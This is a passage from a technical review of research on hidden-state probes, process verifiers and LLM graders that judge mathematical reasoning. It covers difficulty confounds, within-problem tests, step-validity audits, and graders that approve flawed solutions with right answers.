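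The hidden state sometimes adds even less to what the prompt predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correctness was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor built from the prompt, a difference within the variation between test folds. The paper suggests this is because an answer's correctness depends on facts about the world, which the model need not represent.

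Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained results more favourable to the probe. On the factual datasets other than trivia, it predicted success better than a classifier on general-purpose text embeddings of the question, often by a wide margin. For Llama 3.3 70B on the city questions, the probe scored 0.88 and the classifier 0.67. On trivia, the classifier did slightly better for five of their six models. The embeddings presumably supported guesses specific to trivia, while the hidden state held something about what the particular model knows. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, likewise found that hidden states before generation encode a model-specific difficulty that differs systematically from human judgments of difficulty.

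So a probe can read how hard a question is for this particular model, as well as the question's subject or length. That is useful, but this difficulty is still a property of the question and is the same for every attempt.

### What the first tokens add

Bulut also tested whether the start of an attempt helps predict its success beyond what the problem's difficulty already predicts. He fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once on held-out problems. Two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 competition problems. The baseline predictor used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, a few counts such as its length, and which model was attempting it. The fuller predictor also used fifteen summaries of the run's first 512 tokens, such as how uncertain the model was about each next token and how far its hidden state moved between tokens.

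Adding the features raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.853, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, and the test's own criterion required an interval above zero. On a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, the added features lowered the AUROC. These results are weak evidence on their own, because the held-out set for the main test had only 33 runs and the interval is compatible with a moderate gain. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked every test run correctly, so no further feature could have helped.

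The reconstructed probe described at the start is stronger evidence because it had 256 attempts per problem. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems. Bulut built it to match a 2025 result by Joey David, who had used one trace per problem and reported 0.84. Bulut repeated the test at ten points between the 4th and the 512th token. The within-problem AUROC stayed near chance throughout, while the pooled figure dropped to 0.586 by the 16th token and was about 0.55 from the 32nd onward.

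A probe that tracked the progress of an attempt should improve as the model writes more. Bulut attributes the decline to the fading of information about the question, which the hidden state still carries just after the prompt, as the model generates text.

The probe may have missed subtler signals because its training data came from many problems, so tracking difficulty lowered the loss far more than tracking any faint sign of how an attempt was going. To check this, Bulut later subtracted each problem's average hidden state, which removes whatever is constant within a problem, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe was also at chance at the fourth token. Its within-problem AUROC reached 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) at the 32nd token and mostly stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

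So there is some information about the attempt early on, but on average only a little. The three problems where separate probes found a strong signal accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failing attempts were the unusually short ones. In the third, the failures were as long as the successes, so the probe must have picked up some other difference.

The within-problem test covers only one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Bulut recomputed that model's hidden states with a compressed copy, whose top prediction matched the saved text about 91% of the time. The hidden states of larger models might carry more information about an attempt, and Bulut doesn't claim that hidden states never carry such information.

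Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a clear early signal of correctness among answers to the same problem. The paper studies a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, which passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered synthetic logic questions that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of each answer, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written.

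Much of this lead disappeared when Kirin gave the baseline some information about the question. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the baseline, which now used token confidence and facts such as the length of the required proof, scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Combining the baseline with the probe gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain just included zero.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, which difficulty cannot explain. But in most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer reached its conclusion first and in 52% of the others. A simple classifier using the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe.

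The probe seems to have recognised answers that were about to rush to a conclusion, which resemble the short failures in Bulut's data. Within-problem comparisons therefore rule out difficulty but not other correlates of correctness. Unlike difficulty, haste is a property of the attempt, so it can help to choose between answers when the hasty one is usually wrong. It may not carry over to other tasks. On grade-school mathematics, where the two kinds of answer hardly differed in timing, Kirin's probe preferred the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs, which is compatible with chance. A second version of the model gave 57%, also inconclusive.

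### Reading at the answer

Zhang and colleagues put their probe at the end of each intermediate answer, where the model has a result to assess. This is the best reason to think that Bulut's findings might not apply to their probe. The probe also became more accurate as the model neared an answer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, its accuracy reached 79% at the end of a piece of reasoning, 14 points higher than it was a tenth of the way through. A probe reading a difficulty signal that fades after the prompt would not produce that pattern.

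Even so, they report neither a question-only baseline nor a comparison within problems. Their AIME test set has only 30 problems, each with several intermediate answers, so a probe could score considerably higher by recognising which problems a model tends to solve. Bulut predicts that the two controls would substantially lower the published figures, but did not run them on these data.

The early-stopping results also don't show whether the probe reads correctness or only difficulty. At about the same number of tokens, stopping when the probe was confident gave 87.4% accuracy, against 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers. A probe that read only difficulty could also beat a fixed number, because it would stop the model at the first answer on easy problems and let it continue on hard ones. A fairer test would compare the probe with a rule that sets the stopping point from the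 question alone.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that position matters. It studies token-level certainty, meaning how strongly a model favours particular next tokens over the rest. For all five models and all four measures tested, certainty predicted which questions a model would answer correctly better than it separated right from wrong responses to the same question. Information about difficulty was available early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. For four of the models, certainty over the answer tokens alone separated right from wrong responses better than certainty over the reasoning.

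Results for agents are mixed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the visible behaviour of coding agents. On one collection of runs by Llama models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, although many of the shorter runs had ended by then. On another collection, from Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC was still at chance after twenty turns.

The clearest within-problem signal comes from code. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly blank sequence instead of adding one token at a time. They compared passing with failing attempts at the same problem. Probes on each model's best layer had a within-problem AUROC between about 0.68 and 0.82.

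In a follow-up on one of these models, DiffuCoder-7B, the figure was 0.842, from 95 attempts at 19 problems. The researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which biases such figures upwards, especially with so few problems.

They also tested the probe on pairs of programs that differed by one small edit, such as `<` in place of `<=`, where one version passed its tests and the other failed. The two versions have the same difficulty and nearly the same length and style. DiffuCoder's probe still ranked the passing version higher about two times in three, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. The probe is far from reliable, but this result is hard to explain unless it is somewhat sensitive to whether the program works.

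A developer may not need a probe to get this information. On the 19 problems where the probe scored 0.842, the model's certainty about its own tokens scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, certainty scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.703 to 0.677.

### Uses of a difficulty signal

The verifier in the invented example is useless for choosing among ten attempts at a problem, but it works well for the many applications that only need to predict which questions a model will get wrong. A system that answered only the problems with a score of 1 would be right 90% of the time instead of 50%, and it could refer the others to a person or a stronger model.

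Lugoloobi and colleagues use probes in this way to send each question to the model most likely to succeed. *LLM Router* (2026) extends the idea to closed models, whose hidden states are not public. An open model reads the question, and a classifier on its hidden states predicts whether the closed model would answer correctly. Routing happens before any model has answered, so information about a particular attempt would not help, and pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure of the predictor.

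Difficulty can also guide how much computation each problem gets. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget. They solved more tasks by choosing which ones to attempt than by stopping runs that seemed likely to fail.

Zhou and colleagues used certainty at the start of a response as a signal of difficulty to decide how many responses to generate for a question, and certainty near the end to weight each response's vote on the final answer. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy with 82% fewer tokens than a plain majority vote over 256 responses, which reached 78.7%. Most of the reduction in tokens came from the difficulty signal. The gain from weighting the votes depended on the model.

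Bulut accepts the case for routing and adds that choosing between traces of the same problem also relies on the difficulty signal. The decomposition contradicts the second claim, because a score that depends only on the problem is the same for every trace of that problem. If a probe improves the choice among traces, it must be reading something besides difficulty.

Even when difficulty is the right thing to measure, its relation to the target can change with the data. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a difficulty probe by training it to predict how long a model would reason about a problem. They used it to predict whether a correct answer would survive changes to the problem, such as rewording or an added contradictory premise. On competition problems, they treated easy problems as robust and were right in 28 of 34 cases, with an AUROC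 of 0.88.

On a second set of mathematics problems the AUROC was 0.35, so the easier problems were now the more fragile ones. The likely cause is how the second set was made. One kind of change, moving the problem to a different setting, determined most of the labels, and the set's makers had applied it more often to easy problems than to hard ones. The probe was reading difficulty in both cases, but a developer who had tested it only on the competition problems would not have known that its predictions could reverse.

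## Step probes that read the final answer

A probe's score can depend on the attempt, and not only on the problem's difficulty, without helping to find the faulty step. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on outcome labels for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It identified wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. Wrong attempts also tended to get higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem, so the scores didn't reflect difficulty alone. Yet the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on the first step alone, when, according to the paper, no error had appeared in the text, so it was detecting something other than a faulty step. Using the probe to choose among twelve attempts gave 62% accuracy, against 75% for a majority vote.

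Testing whether a probe tracks the validity of individual steps requires separating step validity from the trace's outcome. *Outcome Is Not Verification*, an audit submitted anonymously to a journal in 2026, does this with arithmetic and logic problems that a program generates and checks.

### One step in two worlds

The audit uses pairs of problems that have the same structure and differ in one input. Each problem in a pair is called a world. Suppose that in one world the first main step gives $u_1 = 6$, and the next step adds $x_2 = 4$ and reads "u2 = u1 + x2 = 10". In the other world, a different input makes $u_1 = 7$, so the same line is wrong because the total should be 11.

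For each pair, the program stores a correct trace for each world and a spliced trace, which belongs to the changed world but copies the affected steps from the original. The spliced trace is recoverable if the changed input feeds only a side calculation, so the final answer is still right, and doomed if it feeds the main calculation. The logic problems work the same way, with facts and rules in place of numbers. Each has three main steps, two side steps and an answer.

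Every copied step therefore exists in two versions with identical text, one valid and one invalid. A probe can distinguish them only by using what the model has computed from the rest of the context.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reads these traces without writing any of them. For each step, the audit averages the model's last four layers over the step's tokens and feeds the result to a linear scorer. It trains four scorers:

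- one on the last step of each trace, with outcome labels
- one on every step, with outcome labels
- one on every step, with local-validity labels
- one on every step, with local-validity labels and an extra term that rewards putting the identical steps in the right order.

The scorer given only last steps shows how well the hidden states predict the outcome. Its AUROC was 0.625 in arithmetic and 0.972 in logic. The main comparison is between outcome labels and local-validity labels on every step, using the same hidden states, steps and type of scorer.

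### Flip accuracy and the process-verification score

The audit measures flip accuracy, or FlipAcc, on the pairs of identical steps. It is the share of pairs in which the valid version gets the higher score:

$$\text{FlipAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[s(\text{valid}_i) > s(\text{invalid}_i)\big]$$

The process-verification score, or PVS, compares different steps with each other but holds the outcome fixed:

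$$\text{PVS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

Here $\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}}$ is the probability that a valid step scores above an invalid one when both come from traces with right answers, and $\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same probability for traces with wrong answers.

A verifier that reads only the outcome gets a PVS of exactly 0.5. It gives every step in a right-answer trace the same score, say 0.9, and every step in a wrong-answer trace a different score, say 0.1. Every comparison in $\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}}$ is then a tie at 0.9, and ties count as half, so the result is 0.5. The wrong-answer traces also give 0.5, because every comparison there is a tie at 0.1.

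An ordinary AUROC for validity would overstate how well the same verifier judges validity, as it did in the earlier table of 1,000 steps. The sizes of the audit's datasets imply that 32 of every 35 valid arithmetic steps are in right-answer traces, while 4 of every 7 invalid ones are in wrong-answer traces. A verifier that read only the outcome would therefore have an AUROC of 0.74.

| | Outcome labels | Local-validity labels |
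|---|---|---|
| FlipAcc, arithmetic | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| FlipAcc, logic | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| PVS, arithmetic | 0.679 | 0.730 |
| PVS, logic | 0.697 | 0.975 |

These figures come from a single run per domain. In a smaller pilot with three runs, local-validity labels gave the higher PVS every time.

The logic result is the clearest evidence in the audit. A linear scorer trained on outcome labels mostly failed to read validity from these hidden states, even though a linear scorer could do so almost perfectly. In arithmetic, changing the labels helped much less. The audit doesn't establish why, but a 4-billion-parameter model may not recompute each total as it reads. If so, its hidden states would contain little information about correctness for a scorer to learn, whatever the labels.

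A scorer could still get a high PVS without checking whether each step is valid. In a doomed trace, the invalid steps are always main steps or the answer, and the valid ones are always side steps. In a recoverable trace, only side steps are invalid. A scorer using only the outcome and each step's role could therefore reach a PVS of about 0.91 in arithmetic and 0.93 in logic. FlipAcc avoids this problem because the two versions of a step have the same role. Such a scorer would reach a FlipAcc of only 0.83 in logic, so the perfect score there rules it out.

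### Why outcome labels do well on flips

A FlipAcc of 0.845 or 0.995 looks surprising if outcome labels teach a scorer to read the outcome, but it is partly explained by where the invalid steps come from. The valid version of each step comes from a trace with a right answer, while the invalid version often comes from a trace that ends in a wrong answer. When it does, a scorer can order the pair correctly from the outcome alone.

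| | Arithmetic | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the invalid step in a wrong-answer trace | 4 in 7 | 4 in 6 |
| Pairs with both steps in right-answer traces | 3 in 7 | 2 in 6 |
| Expected FlipAcc from reading only the outcome | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The bottom row gives full credit for pairs whose outcomes differ and half credit for the rest, where the scorer has to guess. The audit's formula gives no credit for exact ties, but scores from real hidden states almost never tie. In arithmetic, outcome labels score only about 0.06 above a pure outcome reader, and local-validity labels score about 0.08 above it. FlipAcc would be a stricter test if it used only pairs from recoverable traces.

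Reading the final answer cannot explain the scorer's 0.995 in logic. Even if it correctly ordered every pair that includes a wrong final answer, it must also have correctly ordered at least 98% of the pairs in which both answers are right, so it was responding to the invalid step itself.

Outcome labels can teach this because validity helps predict the outcome. In the logic data, two thirds of invalid steps come from wrong-answer traces, compared with one in fifteen valid steps. A sign of invalidity in the hidden state therefore lowers the expected label, and the probe learns to use it.

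The same scorer can have a PVS of only 0.697 because PVS requires more sensitivity to validity than the paired comparison does. A scorer might take 0.01 off for an invalid step, while its scores vary by 0.2 with the step's role and the numbers involved. Most of that variation cancels when two matched steps are compared, so the 0.01 decides their order, but between different steps the variation is much larger than the 0.01. A verifier has to judge steps without a matching valid version to compare them with, so PVS is closer to what a user needs.

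The scorer with the extra ranking term supports this reading. It had the best FlipAcc in arithmetic, 0.907, but its PVS was 0.703, below the 0.730 from local-validity labels alone. In logic, its PVS fell from 0.975 to 0.796. Training the scorer to order identical steps improved that ordering but made it worse at telling valid steps from invalid ones in general.

### Failures in a model's own reasoning

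A program wrote the audit's traces and placed the errors. Subhnil and colleagues instead studied wrong attempts at hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. For about 60% of these steps, they estimated the model's chance of success from that point using 8 or 16 rollouts.

This chance can fall and then recover, so they took the highest value at a given step or any later one. They call a trace unrecoverable from the point where this maximum drops to 10% or less, and they sort wrong traces into three types:

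- A capability gap is unrecoverable before the model has written anything.
- A near miss stays recoverable to the end, so another try from the last step might work.
- A single-step failure (the paper's term is PIT) starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable at a particular step.

Capability gaps made up more than half of the wrong traces from both models.

The step after which a model can no longer recover may be locally valid. A model can make a slip and correct it later, or take a valid step towards a method it can't carry through. A probe could therefore be good at judging local validity but poor at finding the step that ends recovery.

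Their main probe was a small transformer trained on outcome labels, with each trace's label copied to every step. They counted a wrong trace as missed if, at the last step, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 81% of single-step failures, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses.

The high miss rates are not very surprising. Only about 17% of that model's traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe needs strong evidence before its predicted chance of correctness falls below 50%. The difference between failure types is more informative. Subhnil and colleagues controlled for trace length, problem difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success. At 8 billion parameters, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss single-step failures than near misses. At 4 billion, the difference was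 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum the team had set in advance for an effect worth counting.

So the probe does badly on traces that one step ruined, where a user would most want a step verifier. It isn't clear that the hidden states are the cause. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.77 for the larger model, against 0.81 for the probe. The probe's lead is statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 the team had required. The team did not measure which types of failure the text classifier misses, so it may do badly on the same traces.

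Another probe on the same hidden states, trained on rollout success rates instead of the outcome for wrong traces, ranked the failures in the opposite order. It scored a random single-step failure above a random near miss 40% of the time, compared with 76% for the outcome-trained probe. Its labels push it toward scoring near misses higher, since a near miss still has a success rate above 10% at the last sampled step and a single-step failure doesn't. The labels may not explain the whole reversal, because the two probes also weighted the steps differently and had different training schedules. The outcome-trained probe could also use only the steps up to the one it was scoring, while the other could use the whole trace. Both rankings depend a good deal on the probe's design, so a developer couldn't treat either one as simply a fact about the model.

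Finding the decisive step was even harder. The baseline used only the length of the trace and always predicted a step the same fraction of the way through. This works tolerably because the decisive step typically comes about three quarters of the way through. A prediction counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the decisive one.

| Probe | Model | Probe's hit rate | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
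| Trained on the decisive step itself | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Trained on outcome labels | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Trained on rollout success rates | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The length rule's figure differs between comparisons because each used different traces. The probe trained on the decisive step matters most because its labels marked exactly what it was supposed to detect. It scored slightly lower than the length rule in all ten runs.

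This doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information, for two reasons. A flaw in the extraction took the last step's vector from an earlier step in about half of the traces. The labels are also noisy. When the team relabelled 815 of the single-step failures with a different number of rollouts, 84 changed type. Subhnil and colleagues think the label noise matters more than the extraction flaw. The average of five of the probes trained on the decisive step beat the length rule by 2.6 points in one of two configurations, so these probes seem to read something besides length.

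### A probe that detects the error but not the outcome

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found nearly the reverse pattern. They generated 500 arithmetic word problems with two to four stages and showed each model two versions of the same conversation. The result of the first stage was correct in one version and wrong in the other, for example off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The original question and the prompt for the next stage were the same in both.

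A linear probe trained to tell the two versions apart had an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997 across five model variants. Difficulty can't explain this, because both versions contain the same problem. But among the conversations with an error, the probe's score did not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

The second finding is weaker than the first. Goel and colleagues used the score of a probe trained to detect errors, and a probe trained to predict failure might have done better. The four variants in ordinary mode also solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without an error, so there were few right answers that an error could make wrong.

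They ran two controls on detection. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the training split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, so the probe had not memorised particular problems. In the second control, they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every held-out kind of error, including off-by-one errors, where the wrong number looks most like the right one.

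One of Goel and colleagues' own measurements is a reason for caution. A probe on the average of all the token vectors before the model's first layer reached about 0.91 on one model. That average reflects roughly which numbers and words are present but not how they relate, so the probe cannot have checked the arithmetic. The problems come from twelve templates with fixed sets of inputs, so correct results may recur often enough for wrong ones to look unusual. Goel and colleagues point out that a probe on the last token alone was at chance before the first layer, but any probe would be, because the last token is the same in both versions.

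Some of the 0.98 may therefore come from odd-looking numbers. The audit's logic results are better evidence that a probe can read validity, since the invalid steps there use exactly the same text as valid ones.

The disagreement with Subhnil and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Goel and colleagues labelled the errors directly, so their probe was not trained on outcomes. It only had to detect that something earlier in the conversation was wrong, and they leave identifying the stage to future work. They also used a program to insert the errors into short, simple calculations. When a model makes its own mistake in a long competition problem, its hidden states may contain no sign of the mistake, because a model able to recognise it might not have made it.

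Detecting the error did not help much to repair it either. When the probe flagged a stage, the team had the model write four versions of the next stage and kept the one with the lowest error score. For Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. Having the model redo the flagged stage corrected only slightly more answers than it spoiled.

### Training on step labels

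The obvious remedy is to label the steps, which helped the process reward models described earlier. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) show that labeling can also be cheap. They spent $200 to have a language model judge every step in about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems, then trained probes with under 10 million parameters on the labels.

They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards a verifier for flagging many of the wrong steps with few false alarms. A random scorer gets roughly the share of steps that are wrong. For Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the results were:

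| | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random scorer | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Best probe | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The process reward models in this comparison were up to 810 times larger than the probes. The best probe learned from labels that Qwen3-8B produced for its own steps, so it didn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

The judge has access to the correct final answer when it labels the steps for both training and testing, which is the weak point. Its agreement with human labels was good, at 95% of steps in one mathematics dataset and about 90% elsewhere. But access to the answer may make the judge more likely to mark a step as faulty when the trace's final answer is wrong, and the labels would then partly reflect the outcome. Scoring right-answer and wrong-answer traces separately, as PVS does, would show how much of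 the probes' performance depends on this.

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) also used step labels, to train a detector that finds the first error in a trace. It beat the alternatives on data like its training data but collapsed on other datasets and models. Two of their choices could let the detector rely on whether the final answer is correct when it scores a step. They label every step after the first error as incorrect, even if it is valid, because they reason that it builds on a corrupted state. The detector also reads the whole trace, including the final answer, before it scores any step.

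A second version of their detector did carry over to new datasets and models, but it uses the true labels of the trace it is scoring to work out what correct steps in that trace look like. Because it needs those labels, it can be used to measure what the hidden states contain but not as a verifier.

The audit found a similar weakness even with labels computed exactly by a program. The problems in the audit come in three wordings, and the full-size experiment kept one of them out of training. Each scorer's prediction for the first invalid step in a trace was the first step it scored below a threshold. On the unseen wording, scorers trained on outcome labels did much better in arithmetic, finding the correct step in 0.671 of cases, against 0.438 for those trained on local-validity labels. In logic, local-validity labels stayed ahead, 0.883 to 0.753.

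The arithmetic figure for outcome labels gives little reason to think they located errors at all. Two of every three stored traces contain no error, and the correct response to those is to flag nothing. A scorer that never flagged a step would therefore be right 0.667 of the time, almost exactly what outcome labels achieved.

The drop to 0.438 on the unseen wording is still a real failure. The scorer trained on local validity did so much worse there than a scorer that never flags anything that it must have raised false alarms on at least a third of the error-free traces. Its average over all three wordings was 0.626, against 0.669 for the never-flagging scorer, so it must have been ahead on the two wordings it had seen, by about 0.72 to 0.67.

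The threshold probably caused the loss. The audit set it using the familiar wordings, and a new wording can shift every score up or down while leaving the order of the steps much the same. The order held up fairly well on the unseen wording, where PVS in arithmetic was 0.691 with local-validity labels and 0.655 with outcome labels. If the threshold is the cause, a developer could recover much of the loss by resetting it on a few labelled traces in the new wording.

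## Graders that approve bad reasoning when the answer is right

Instead of training a probe, a developer can ask a language model to write an assessment of a whole solution and then mark it. The grader can check whether each step follows from the ones before it, or it can solve the problem itself, compare the answers and mostly ignore the steps. Both methods usually give the same mark, because most solutions with right answers are also soundly reasoned.

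Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset on which the two methods give different marks. It has 1,001 solutions to grade-school and competition mathematics problems. Each ends in the right answer to the original problem but has one of four flaws in its reasoning:

- Missing premise: the question lacks a fact that the solution still uses.
- Missing reasoning: the solution skips an essential step.
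- Shuffled reasoning: the steps are in random order.
- Circular reasoning: the solution asserts the answer in academic-sounding prose without deriving it.

A grader that only compared answers would approve nearly all of these. (The missing premise is a partial exception, since an attempt to solve the altered problem ought to reveal that something is missing.)

There are also two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with correct reasoning and correct answers and one with both wrong. Comparing answers is enough to grade both controls correctly, so a grader that does well on them but badly on solutions with flawed reasoning and right answers is probably relying on the answer. This comparison is imperfect because the wrong-answer solutions contain ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or a misread question, which may be easier to notice than a missing or misplaced step.

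The graders gave marks from 0 to 3, using a rubric with six worked examples. A mark of 3 counted as approval and anything lower as rejection. The reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, approved at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. On the flawed solutions they did much worse:

| Grader | Flawed solutions rejected |
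|---|---|
| GPT o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People (grade-school problems only) | 74.5% |

Newer models were not always better. In the first version of the paper, GPT 5.4 rejected 47.9%, slightly fewer than GPT 5.

A language model wrote the wrong-answer solutions, so the graders might have recognised its style instead of the errors. To check this, Sun and colleagues had the model write 240 new wrong-answer solutions that imitated the original solutions. Five models still rejected between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

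### Flaw or grading convention

In one problem, Jake is watching a 52-hour show. He watches for half a day on Monday, four hours on Tuesday and a quarter of a day on Wednesday. On Thursday he watches for half as long as on the first three days combined. The question is how many hours are left for Friday. The first three days come to 22 hours and Thursday to 11, which leaves 19 hours for Friday.

The shuffled solution starts by adding 22 and 11, before explaining either number, and subtracts the total from 52. Then it adds up the first three days, and it works out the hours for Monday, Thursday and Wednesday only at the end. GPT 5.4 recalculated every value, found that they all matched and gave the solution a 3, describing the order as "not ideal" but not a real flaw.

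There is a case for that verdict, since all the necessary calculations are there. Whether to penalize a missing step can be just as debatable. In another problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 gave it full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally", and many teachers would agree.

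The rubric is clear about shuffled steps. One of its six examples is a correct solution with the steps out of order, and it gets a 1, so a grader that gives such a solution a 3 is not following its instructions. The rubric is less clear about missing steps. It lists logical leaps among the serious errors, but no example loses marks for one. One example leaves out a subtraction, but the only reason given for its mark of 0 is that the solution invents facts that aren't in the question.

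The human results show a similar difference. Sun and colleagues gave the same rubric to 195 people in the United States with at least a secondary education, who scored close to chance on missing steps. If the four flaws were about equally common in the test, they must have averaged about 83% on the other three. A model's failure to penalise missing steps is weak evidence of a bias towards right answers, because people given the same instructions often don't penalise them either. The models' low scores on shuffled steps are stronger evidence of that bias.

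Two differences also weaken the comparison with people somewhat. People graded only grade-school problems, which were easier for the models to grade than competition problems. People were also stricter in general, rejecting 17% of the sound solutions, while no reasoning model rejected more than 9.5%.

### How the final answer affects the verdict

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways, starting with the graders' written reasoning. They used a language model to classify it by whether the grader solved the problem first or went through the steps, and by whether it missed, excused or penalised the flaw. On many flawed solutions, the graders solved the problem first and then missed or excused the flaw, but they did not excuse flaws when the answer was wrong.

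These categories are rough. The language model agreed with the researchers' hand labels on about 75% of 100 examples. It classed GPT 5.4's assessment of the Jake solution as missing the flaw, although GPT 5.4 had mentioned the scrambled order.

The second kind of evidence comes from probes on open models. The researchers sorted solutions into three groups: sound ones that the model approved, flawed ones that it rejected, and flawed ones that it approved. They trained a linear probe on the first two groups, using the model's hidden state at the end of the solution, before it had written any assessment. For GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe was about 89% accurate on new examples from those two groups. On the flawed solutions that the model had approved, the probe did worse than chance.

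Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of validity. But the model's verdict was correct in both training groups, so it correlated with validity, and the probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead. The probe would then fail on exactly the solutions the model misjudged.

The groups also differed in the kinds of flaw they contained. GPT-oss-20B rejected 94% of circular solutions but only 23% of shuffled ones. As a result, most of the solutions that fooled the model had shuffled or missing steps, while the most common flawed examples in the probe's training data were circular. The probe may have learned to recognise pompous prose from these circular examples.

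A probe trained on all three groups can't rely on the verdict in this way. On average, it was still near chance on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had approved, but its results differed widely between flaws. The probe flagged 84% of all shuffled solutions, while the model rejected 23%. Even if the probe flagged every solution that the model rejected, it must also have flagged about four in five of those that the model approved. On missing premises, the probe did no better than the model, flagging 66% of solutions while the model rejected 68%.

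So GPT-oss-20B's hidden state contains a sign that the steps are out of order, but the model usually approves the solution anyway. The right answer may be overriding that sign, or the model may detect the disorder and treat it as harmless, as GPT 5.4 did with Jake.

The third method, patching, tests directly whether the answer affects the verdict. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had approved, added 1 to the final answer and recorded the hidden states at the answer's tokens. Then they ran the model on the original solution, replaced its hidden states at those tokens with the recorded ones and let it write its assessment. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed from correct to incorrect, along with the effect of simply changing the answer in the text:

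| Model | Answer changed in the text | Hidden states replaced at every layer | Hidden states replaced at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The single layer was the one where a probe best predicted validity. The rates for different kinds of flaw ranged from 40% to 67% and did not differ significantly. The final answer therefore influences the verdict whichever kind of flaw the solution has. Patching also avoids the problem with the control sets, because the flaw stays the same.

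However, the altered answer is a new error, and a model can reject the solution for that reason alone. GPT-oss-20B first approved a circular solution to an algebra problem. After patching, it rejected the solution because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and did not cite the circular reasoning in its explanation. The experiment shows that a wrong answer often leads to rejection, but not that the model would have caught the flaw if the right answer hadn't been there. Removing the final answer would be a better test, since the flaw would then be the only reason to reject.

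These models don't rely entirely on matching answers. A grader that did would have rejected every solution whose answer became wrong, but Qwen3-4B still approved about half of them. Graders can also be too generous when there is no final answer to match. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that gave too much credit to polished but invalid proofs.

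### Labels that depend on later steps

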